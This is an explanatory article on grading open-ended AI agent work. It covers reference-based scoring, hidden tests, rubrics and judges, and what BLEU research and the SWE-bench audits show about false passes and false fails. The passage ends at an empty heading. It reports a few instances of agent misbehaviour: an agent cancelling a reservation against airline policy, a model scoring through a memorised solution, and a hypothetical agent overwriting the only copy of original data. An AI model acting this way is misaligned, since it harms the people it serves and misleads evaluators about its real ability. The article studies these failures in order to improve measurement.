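# Grading open-ended agent work when many correct solutions exist

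## What is graded, and what makes a grade reliable

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Given a request, it runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it submits its work. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring method. In older benchmarks, each question has one right answer, and scoring means checking the response against a key. Newer benchmarks use tasks that a company might give to an employee or a freelancer, such as repairing a program or writing a report. Nobody can write a complete key for such work, because two competent people will do it differently and may both do it well. The score comes from a grader, which can be a formula, a set of tests, a language model or a person, and graders sometimes score work incorrectly.

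A long-horizon task is one that would take a skilled person hours or days and that an agent does in many steps. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) give average human times per task for three benchmarks: 2 hours for APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and corporate law), 7 hours for GDPval (44 occupations) and 29 hours for the Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects). The 29-hour average is based on times the freelancers reported themselves. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes terminal tasks that take an agent hundreds of interactions.

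The deliverable is what the agent hands in: a code change, report, spreadsheet, design or changed database. The trajectory is the full record of its steps, tool calls and tool outputs. The two can conflict. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic advises developers to grade the deliverable more often than the trajectory, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the task's designers did not foresee.

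### An invented task with three good solutions

Suppose a retailer's sales file holds two years of orders. Some orders appear twice, some lack a region, returns appear as negative quantities, and one branch entered its prices in another currency. An agent has to clean the data and write a one-page memo for the sales manager on how sales changed and what to do next. The task might take an analyst an afternoon.

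To write the *revenue memo*, an analyst deletes the duplicates and any orders without a region, subtracts returns, and converts everything to one currency. The memo is in plain prose, and its main point is that revenue rose 6 percent, mostly in the north.

For the *volume memo*, the analyst instead keeps the orders without a region under "unknown" and counts units. The analyst uses a chart and four bullet points to tell the manager that the company sold 3 percent fewer units, that price rises of about 9 percent hid the drop, and that another rise would be risky.

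The *customer memo* groups orders by buyer and is mostly a small table. Ten customers bring in almost half the revenue, two of them have stopped ordering, and the manager should call those two.

A manager could use any of these, yet one opens with growth and another with decline. Real analysts, both AI and human, diverge in the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. For the hypothesis about trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and the choice between measuring volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95 percent of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was 0.25 points or less. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) describe a 2018 study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees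 give more red cards to dark-skinned players; 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. According to *Grading the Grader* (2026), data-analysis agents are hard to evaluate partly because small differences in method can give plausible but materially different results, and more than one answer may be correct.

### Four ways to score it

**Comparison with a reference.** The grader measures how close the output is to a reference, which is a human-made solution. BLEU, the best-known formula for this in translation, counts the word sequences that the output shares with the reference. For a short answer, such as a revenue total, a program can search for the expected text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such a search must handle negations and agents that list every possible answer. When the output is a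 whole memo and the reference is the revenue memo, the customer memo scores badly because the two have little in common.

**Hidden tests and final-state checks.** A hidden test is a program that the agent doesn't see, which runs on the deliverable and passes or fails it. SWE-bench, for instance, runs a software project's tests on the agent's code change. A final-state check compares a database after the agent's work with the state a correct solution would leave. For the sales task, a test could open the cleaned file and confirm that no order number occurs twice. These methods are fast and repeatable, but they depend on the assumptions of whoever wrote them. For example, a test that requires the exact number of rows left after deleting orders without a region will fail an analyst who kept those orders.

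A **rubric** is a list of criteria for one task, often weighted, which the grader checks one at a time. Three points might go to removing duplicates, two to explaining how returns were treated, and three to a recommendation that follows from the figures. APEX-Agents uses rubrics, with a judge (a language model used as grader) checking each item. A rubric can miss merits that nobody listed. For example, the finding about the two lost customers may match no item. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, gives such unmatched content neither credit nor penalty, and subtracts points only for statements that contradict the rubric.

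In a **side-by-side comparison**, an expert sees two solutions to the same task and says which is better, or that they are equally good. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, one of the two is a professional's work. Nobody has to write criteria for quality in advance, but the result is only relative, and an expert must read both solutions carefully, which takes time and money.

| Method | What someone must prepare | Who or what can carry it out |
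|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | At least one human solution | A program for short answers or with a formula; a person or judge for longer work |
| Hidden tests, final-state check | Test programs, or a description of the correct end state | A program |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, usually with weights | A person or a judge; a program for mechanical items |
| Side-by-side comparison | A second solution to the same task | A person, or a judge as a cheaper substitute |

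### Reliability and validity

Educational testing uses two terms, reliability and validity, that help describe how good a grader is. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines reliability as the consistency of scores over repeated applications of a measurement procedure. For agent work, a repeated application can mean another rater (a person used as grader), another judge, another run or another sample of tasks. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the score for a particular use, so the same grader can be valid for one use and not for another. For example, a program that counts words can check whether a memo fits on a page, but not whether its analysis is right.

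A program that awards points for a one-page length, a chart and a paragraph headed "Recommendation" gives the same memo the same score on each of a hundred runs, so its scores are perfectly reliable. They are not a valid measure of analytical quality, because the program gives full marks to a *flawed memo* whose author forgot to convert the second currency and reports 31 percent growth.

The reverse case is less clear-cut, because low reliability limits what a single grade can show, but averaging recovers much of the loss. Suppose sales managers grade the memos out of 100 and attend to the right things, but some are strict and others lenient, so their grades have a standard deviation of 15 points around a sound average. If nine managers grade a memo independently, the standard deviation of their average is 15 divided by the square root of 9, or 5 points. Averaging would not fix the page-length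 program's grades, because the program doesn't check for currency errors.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still often disagree with a check of the outcome. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A judge that read each transcript twice repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's final-state check on only 56.2 percent of conversations. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

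Disagreement between two graders does not show which one is wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. The final-state check matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82 percent of cases, and the judge matched them in 58 percent. The main judge was a small model from 2025 that did not see the policy. A better judge helped only partly. The strongest one passed 6 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. The sample is small and both annotators worked for the same organisation, but the gap between how consistent the verdicts were and how often they were right is far too wide for these limitations to explain.

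In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first, which would agree with itself perfectly. Of the 16 judges they tested for both self-agreement and position preference, two had self-agreement above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position. The combination is therefore worth checking for, though most of the judges did not show it.

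When the question is agreement between graders, raw percentages flatter. If two raters each pass 80 percent of all memos and decide at random, they will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of them. Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Raters who agree on 84 percent of the memos in this example have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to graded scales. The correction matters in practice. When Im's two annotators met to align their criteria for policy compliance, their raw agreement rose from 65 to 74 percent, but both had also begun to answer "compliant" more often, and kappa was still only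 0.31.

### False fails, false passes and grader bias

A false fail is good work marked wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95 percent after the grading and tasks were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive setup. Checkers written by language models have similar faults. *VerifierBench* (2026) traced false fails in 12 tasks to checks that the task did not justify, such as rejecting a permitted way of representing the answer. The paper selected failures in order to explain them, so the count does not show how common they are.

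A false pass is incorrect work graded as correct. On tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, some requests are impossible and the agent should refuse them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent returning empty responses passed 38 percent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because doing nothing, like refusing, leaves the database in the correct state. The weakness persists in tau2-bench, where *Veritas* (2026) found 23 tasks in which the official check gives full marks to an agent that does nothing.

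A grader can reject valid work or accept bad work, and both errors can be measured by testing it on work of known quality. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, tested its grader on 96 reference solutions, 85 alternative valid solutions and 21 empty deliveries. After repairs, the grader accepted all of the valid work and rejected all of the empty work. However, the alternatives came from only a few types of task, and empty deliveries are the easiest bad work to catch. A polished memo with a currency error would be a harder test.

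What such errors do to a benchmark result depends on whether they fall evenly. Let p be the share of tasks that a system really does well, f the share of its good work that the grader fails, and g the share of its bad work that the grader passes. The reported pass rate is then, on average,

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

Suppose two systems do 60 and 50 percent of the tasks well, and the grader rejects 20 percent of each system's good work and accepts 10 percent of its bad work. Their benchmark scores will average 52 and 45 percent. Both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7, but the better system still leads. Random variation around these averages, or noise, decreases as the number of tasks grows.

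Now suppose the better system tends to write bullet points and the grader penalises them, so f rises to 40 percent for this system alone. Its reported score falls to 40 percent, behind the weaker system's 45. This is grader bias, an error that systematically favours some systems or styles. Adding ten thousand tasks would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

The example also shows why researchers check graders at two levels. A task-level check asks whether the grader is right about single pieces of work, and a system-level check asks whether it gets the average score and rank of whole systems right. With evenly spread errors a grader can be poor at the first and good at the second. The two can even favour different graders. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested graders of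 machine translation. Large language models did well at the level of whole systems, Lavie and colleagues found, while baseline metrics that use a reference beat them on single segments of text. (In translation research a metric is an automatic formula or model that scores a translation.)

### Translation as a comparison

Machine translation researchers have faced this measurement problem for more than twenty years. A sentence has many good translations, but a test set usually contains only one, and hiring professional translators to judge every output is expensive. Agent benchmarks have much the same problem. A task has many good solutions but only one reference or set of tests, and experts who could judge the work cost even more per hour than translators.

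Another practice worth borrowing from translation research is testing the graders as well as the systems. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds shared tests in which research groups submit metrics and the organisers compare the scores with human judgments. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites rounds of these tests from 2013 to 2025. When the organisers published a ranking based on metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic quality score to pick one. The official ranking was to come from human evaluation.

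The comparison is weak in three places, and the most serious concerns meaning. A translation has a source text that fixes what it must say, so two good translations of a sentence may share few words but should not contradict each other. The sales file limits what an honest memo can claim, but it doesn't determine which claim should come first, and on harder questions sound analyses can reach opposite answers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data but opposing prior beliefs, and the agents tended towards opposing conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then examined summaries of 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of them at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. The reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so the figure of 31 is uncertain. Still, a grader that treats distance from one reference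 as error would have marked down many analyses that most of the reviewers accepted.

In another respect, agent work is easier to grade than translation, because a program can check parts of it. For example, a program can run a code change or recompute the 6 percent in the revenue memo from the cleaned file. Translation researchers never had this kind of evidence, because no one can run a translation to see whether it works.

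Finally, an agent changes the environment it works in. An agent cleaning sales data might overwrite the only copy of the original file and still submit an excellent memo. A grader that reads only the memo will miss the loss. Methods for scoring translations were not designed to catch this kind of damage, because a translation system leaves the source text unchanged.

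## Scoring against references: what translation research found

The cheapest way to score open-ended work is to have a program measure how closely it resembles a human-made example. Machine translation researchers have relied on this method since 2002, when Kishore Papineni and colleagues published the BLEU formula. A translator writes a reference for each sentence of a test set, and the program compares every system's output with it. The method treats the reference as the right answer, although a sentence has many good translations. Human translations also contain mistakes, as Way pointed out in *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018), so a system can lose points for a correct translation when the reference is wrong.

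### How BLEU works

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. Punctuation marks count as words. For each n, it computes the precision p_n, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so an n-gram is matched at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated ten times would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains "the" only once, clipping lowers that precision to 1/10.

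The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. One low precision lowers this mean sharply, and if any precision is zero, the mean is zero.

Precision takes no account of what an output leaves out, so a system could score well by translating only the easy phrases. The brevity penalty, BP, discourages this. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The full formula is

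BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply them by 100.

Suppose a German sentence has the reference "Sales rose by six percent in the second quarter." One system writes "In the second quarter revenue went up 6 percent." Another writes "Sales fell by six percent in the second quarter." All three sentences have ten words, counting the full stop, so the brevity penalty is 1. Ignoring capital letters, the matches are:

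| | "… revenue went up 6 percent" | "Sales fell by six percent …" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The good translation scores 0.29, and the one that reverses the meaning scores 0.78. BLEU counts matches with any reference, so adding a second reference, "Revenue went up 6 percent in the second quarter," would raise the good translation's score to 0.68, still below the false translation's score.

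BLEU is harsh when applied to a single sentence. Papineni and colleagues designed it for whole documents, and it adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. A system may word one sentence differently from the translator and match the next one closely. Over thousands of sentences these chance differences tend to cancel out, but differences that come from a consistent habit of wording do not.

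### How many good translations there are

BLEU ignores where in the sentence a match occurs, to allow for differences in word order. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn calculated a minimum for the number of ways an output can be reordered without lowering its score. If an output is cut wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair found in the reference, the pieces can be shuffled without losing a match. An output of k words with b matching pairs falls into k − b pieces, so at least (k − b)! orderings score as well as the original.

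The good translation above has (10 − 3)! = 5,040 such orderings, including "6 revenue up . percent went in the second quarter". Callison-Burch and colleagues counted 40,320 for one 18-word output from a 2005 evaluation, and more than 10^73 for some longer ones. Nearly all of these orderings are gibberish, so they are potential false passes. Real systems do not shuffle words at random, and the count falls as outputs get closer to the reference.

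The same evaluation included a realistic case in which, according to the reference, Iran's foreign minister would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. One output garbled the boycott. Another got everything right but used different wording ("will not attend" and "interfering"). The two had similar numbers of matches with the reference, but two human judges gave the first 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy and the second 5 and 4.

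The number of good translations is also enormous. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators list equivalents for short phrases, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government", and then combine these lists into larger phrases until they covered the sentence. This produced a network in which every path is a complete translation. The annotators built networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and each network took one person two hours or more. The median network from a single annotator held 1.5 million English translations for an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million for a Chinese one. Merging the annotators' networks and letting their phrases mix raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

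Even these networks did not contain some translations that professionals had produced independently. To turn a professional's version into the nearest path, a program had to make edits that averaged 19 percent of the length for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as adding an optional "the" or replacing "that" with "this".

The HyTER score is the smallest number of word edits that turns an output into some path in the network, divided by the length of that path. Dreyer and Marcu compared it with an error rate for which a person corrects the output and a program counts the corrections. They report Pearson correlations with this rate, where 1 means that two sets of scores lie on a straight line and 0 means no linear relation. On single Chinese sentences, BLEU reached 0.46 with one reference and 0.61 with four, and HyTER reached 0.71. On Arabic, BLEU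 with four references (0.68) did slightly better than HyTER with billions (0.64). On documents of 64 sentences, BLEU with one reference reached at least 0.96 in both languages, and the networks added almost nothing. The comparison may favor HyTER because the human-based error rate also counts edits.

*Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment in Czech, a language with freer word order and many word endings. Six translators spent up to two hours on each of 50 English sentences. The published collection, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), holds 15,431,447 translations, about 300,000 per sentence. When two translators worked on the same sentence, on average only 4.4 percent of their combined translations appeared in both sets, even though all the translators could consult existing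 versions for ideas.

Bojar and colleagues then computed BLEU with different sets of references and correlated it with the human ranking of the systems.

| References per sentence | 50 sentences | 3,003 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary translation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Four ordinary translations | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| One corrected machine translation | 0.72 | not tested |
| Up to 50,000 translations | 0.78 | not tested |

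Going from one ordinary reference to four raised the correlation by 0.18 on the small test set and 0.05 on the large one. Adding references and adding sentences have partly the same effect, since both average out accidents of wording. This fits the HyTER results, where the networks helped with single Chinese sentences but made no difference for long documents. The correlation levelled off at about 5,000 references.

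The most useful finding for anyone with a small budget is that, in the table, 50 post-edited references, which are machine translations corrected by a translator, do as well as 3,003 ordinary ones. A post-editor leaves the acceptable parts of the output alone, so a remaining difference usually marks an error, whereas a difference from a translation written from scratch may only be another way of putting it. In earlier work that Bojar and colleagues cite, about a third of the words in a system's output matched nothing in the reference, although a manual check found no error in them. However, the post-edits came from a system similar to those in the ranking, and with so few sentences a difference of a few hundredths means little.

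### Changing the kind of reference

By 2019, the English-German system that BLEU ranked first at WMT had differed from the human raters' first choice two years in a row. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that the reference translations were at fault as well as BLEU's formula. They tested BLEU on the 22 English-German systems from WMT 2019, using 1,997 test sentences and the conference's human ratings.

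They ordered three new sets of references from a translation service. For one set, ten professional linguists translated the test set from scratch, without machine translation or other software aids. For the other two, different linguists paraphrased the original references and the new translations. In a pilot, a simple request to paraphrase had produced only minor changes, so the final instructions asked the linguists to change as much as they could without changing the meaning, by starting the sentence at a different point, using synonyms and altering the structure.

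One source sentence is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German reference keeps the English order, bells first and churches second. One paraphrase instead says, in German, that the problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin's fall silent.

The table gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that BLEU and the human raters order alike minus the share they order differently. Other raters scored the references for accuracy from 0 to 100.

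| Reference used for BLEU | Accuracy rating | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Additional translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the additional translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated translation for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated paraphrase for each sentence | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
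| Both translations at once | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases at once | – | 0.79 |
| All four at once | – | 0.75 |

Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, so a rise from 0.72 to 0.79 puts about eight more pairs in the right order. Most pairs are easy to order because they set a strong system against a weak one, so the improvement is clearer among the seven systems that humans rated highest. Raters put Facebook's system first. BLEU ranked it sixth of the seven with the original reference and first with the paraphrased one. The paraphrased reference also put the other six in the human order, apart from two ties.

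Adding a second ordinary translation helped BLEU little. Using both references gave 0.75, slightly less than using the new translation alone. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to translationese, the traces that a source language leaves in a translation. Translators tend to work phrase by phrase, keeping the source's word order and structure and choosing words close to the original, so the result reads less naturally than a text first written in the target language. Because both translators do this, two ordinary references contain much the same kind of German, and a system that writes more natural German matches neither.

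The matches support this explanation. Against the ordinary references, the four-word sequences that Facebook's system matched most often were stock phrases such as the German for ", he said." and "added that". Against the paraphrases, they were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". The paraphrases produce far fewer matches, so Facebook's score drops from 43.6 to 15.1 on the 100-point scale. Most of those matches also occur with the ordinary references. So when BLEU uses all four references at once, the ordinary ones largely determine the score.

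Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own, one trained only on translated text and two that used techniques to make the output more natural. Human raters gave the first system 84.5 and the other two 86.1 and 87.8. BLEU with the original reference ranked the first system highest, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. BLEU with paraphrased references matched the human ranking, at 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, but gaps of 0.2 points are weak evidence.

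The paraphrases had the lowest accuracy ratings but the highest correlations, so accuracy ratings did not predict which single reference would work best. Raters may have marked the paraphrases down partly because a translation that follows the source's structure is easier to check. Quality still mattered, because picking the better-rated of the two ordinary translations for each sentence raised BLEU's tau to 0.78. With each of the five other metrics, this selection did at least as well as the paraphrased original, so the evidence for paraphrasing is strongest for BLEU. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test on the WMT 2018 systems with one paraphrased reference. Tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91 for BLEU and by between 0.06 and 0.10 for four other metrics. Both tests used English-German, so they do not show that paraphrasing works equally well for other language pairs.

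A later study, *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024), found partly contrary results. It compared four Czech translations of the same English news texts, from ordinary agency work to expensive versions by translation scholars, and measured how well metrics matched human scores on single sentences. The best reference came from a good commercial agency, with an average tau of 0.154. The scholars' version reached 0.147, and Zouhar and Bojar suspect that it did worse because the scholars had restructured sentences to avoid translationese. Extra references helped, with most of the gain coming from the first seven. Scoring each output against all four translations and averaging the results raised tau to 0.166.

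The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems over almost 2,000 sentences, enough for chance differences in wording to mostly average out. The style that the references share with some systems still affects the scores. Zouhar and Bojar looked at single sentences, where chance differences in wording dominate. A heavily restructured reference matches few outputs at that level, good or bad, and a second reference with different wording is useful.

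### Comparing meaning, with and without a reference

BLEU gives no credit for a synonym, a weakness that paraphrased references work around and later metrics address directly. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, then matches words in the output and the reference whose numbers are similar. Learned metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET-22 takes the source sentence, the output and a reference, and its training data include human ratings of translations from WMT 2017 to 2019. The newest learned metrics build on large language models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, a WMT submission that starts from Google's open model Gemma 3.

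A metric trained to judge translations may not need a reference at all. COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET-22, takes only the source and the output as input. To measure how much the reference contributes, Zouhar and Bojar ran an older version of COMET with and without one. Its tau was between 0.172 and 0.185 with a reference, depending on which of the four translations served as the reference, and 0.171 without one. BLEU's tau was at most 0.109 with any single reference. On this data, replacing BLEU's formula with a trained model raised tau far more than giving the model a human translation did.

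Large language models can also point out individual errors without a reference. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that several models marked in 225 texts with those that professional translators had marked. It measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors found with the share of marks that are right. GPT-5.2 scored 0.55, and xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric that also marks errors, scored 0.28. A middling score does not necessarily mean poor work, because experts also disagree about where errors are. In English-Russian tests in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a combination of models matched one expert's marks about as well as another expert did, at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

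The 2025 WMT tests gave some reason to doubt that references had become dispensable. The baselines that beat language models on single segments were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which filled the top three groups in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. All three compare the output with a reference, and none is trained on human ratings. chrF only counts the runs of characters that the two share. The organisers called the result surprising, since trained metrics had done better in recent years, and they could not yet explain it.

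The test conditions may explain this result. The organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate and added languages such as Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic. In a language that a model handles poorly, a professional's translation gives the grader information it would otherwise lack, and even a crude comparison can use it. One surprising year is limited evidence. WMT (2026) has since announced another round, which will focus on judging translations in context.

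### When a reference helps, and what that means for reports

A reference helps most when good outputs must be close to it, because differences are then usually errors. This is true of post-edited translations and of tasks whose answer is a single number. A reference can also help a grader that knows too little to judge the work unaided. It does harm when good work can differ from it for reasons unrelated to quality, especially when those differences are more common in some systems' outputs, because the grader is then biased for or against those systems. Extra references help most when there are few test items, provided the references differ from one another in the ways that good outputs do.

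An agent's report meets few of these conditions. In the sales memo example, suppose the only reference is the revenue memo, which is 300 words long, and an agent submits the same text with revenue growth changed from 6 percent to 31 percent. The change breaks one single-word match and at most four of the 297 four-word matches, so the BLEU score is still about 0.99. The volume and customer memos are sound but score close to zero.

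Comparing meaning instead of words solved much of this problem in translation, but it does not solve it for the memos. A metric that captures meaning can treat good translations of a sentence alike, but the volume memo reports a decline and the revenue memo reports growth. The better the metric captures meaning, the more clearly it will detect that difference, and it will count the difference as a fault if it scores similarity to the revenue memo.

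More references would help only if they reflected different analytical choices, such as the choice between dollars and shares that divided Gao and Xiao's agents. Ten more memos that all start from revenue would add about as little as a second translation that follows the source's word order. It would be better to ask a second analyst for a sound memo that starts from a different measure, as Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to change everything but the meaning. This applies a result about sentences to whole reports, where it may not hold as well.

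The way of combining references would have to change too. In translation, it hardly matters whether a program uses the average similarity to several references or the highest. Zouhar and Bojar got 0.166 with the average and 0.165 with the highest. With the memos, an average would lower the volume memo's score because it doesn't also resemble the revenue memo, so only the highest similarity makes sense. Extra references would also take a lot of expert time. At seven hours per task, the average for GDPval, adding one reference to each of 100 tasks would take 700 hours.

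Post-editing suits reports better. An analyst corrects the agent's own memo, changing only what is wrong, and the score depends on the number and seriousness of the corrections. Because the memo is compared with a corrected version of itself, any sound approach can score well. However, an expert has to correct every new deliverable, whereas a stored reference can be reused for every system. The analyst would also need strict instructions, because people who edit tend to change more than they need to. In a study that Way cites, only about half of translators' edits were essential.

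A stored reference is still useful for the parts of a report that have one answer. If the task states which currency to use, how to treat returns and what to measure, revenue growth has a single correct value, such as 6 percent, and a program can check it. An expert's memo can also inform a grader who doesn't know the business, for example by pointing out that one branch entered its prices in another currency. For both uses, someone has to separate what the task determines from what the expert chose. People who write hidden tests have to do the same, and a test that enforces one programmer's choices is effectively a reference.

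## Tests written for one solution

Many coding benchmarks reuse tests that a programmer wrote for one particular change to a program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, established this approach. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and collaborate on code. A user posts an issue, which reports a fault or asks for a feature. A programmer proposes a change to the code, usually with new tests. One of the project's maintainers then reviews the change and merges it into the project.

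### From a merged change to a task

Each task starts from the repository (the project's collection of code) as it stood before the human change. The agent gets this old code and the text of the issue, and must write its own change. A program then runs hidden tests, taken from the human change, on the agent's code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should succeed on code that resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already succeed on the old code, and they catch changes that break something else. The agent passes only if all the tests succeed.

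This procedure doesn't compare the agent's code with the human's, so an agent can solve the issue differently and still pass. That is an advantage over BLEU. But the programmer wrote the tests after deciding how to solve the issue, and the tests only had to check that one solution. They may depend on a detail that the issue never mentions, or fail to catch a mistake that this programmer didn't make.

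OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks with unfair tests or unclear issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and that 500 were kept. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, designed as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories, and the human solutions often span several files. Each task adds a written list of requirements to the issue, to give the agent the details that the tests depend on.

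### Too strict, or too little covered

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user filed an issue saying that pylint's diagram tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent fixes the tool but names its function something else, the tests crash before checking any diagrams.

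Tests can also cover more than the issue asks for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the human-written change fixed three issues, and the tests check all three even though the agent sees only one.

A low-coverage test has the opposite fault, since it can accept incorrect solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the Flipt project that asks for a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The tests check only error handling, so a cache that never stores or retrieves anything passes.

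### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reported on 23 February 2026 that 59.4 percent had serious faults. It selected the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The tests enforced details of one implementation in 35.5 percent of the tasks and checked functions that the issue didn't ask for in 18.8 percent. Another 5.1 percent had various other faults.

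The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. That is still higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10 percent error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's task selection was also better suited to finding strict tests than lax ones, because a model can pass a lax test every time.

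The audit also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. So a strict test can favour a model that has memorised the human solution over one that works out its own good solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

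It withdrew that recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents then examined these several times, running tests and searching the code for hints that might settle an unclear instruction. A researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their review identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

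OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds: overly strict tests, instructions that omit something the tests require, low-coverage tests, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests produce false passes, and the other faults mostly produce false fails. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the engineers' most common finding for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline's for 4.1 percent. Both reviews may have undercounted broken tasks, because neither looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. The engineers may also have overcounted them, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks can become too ready to find fault.

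### What a score of 80.3 percent can mean

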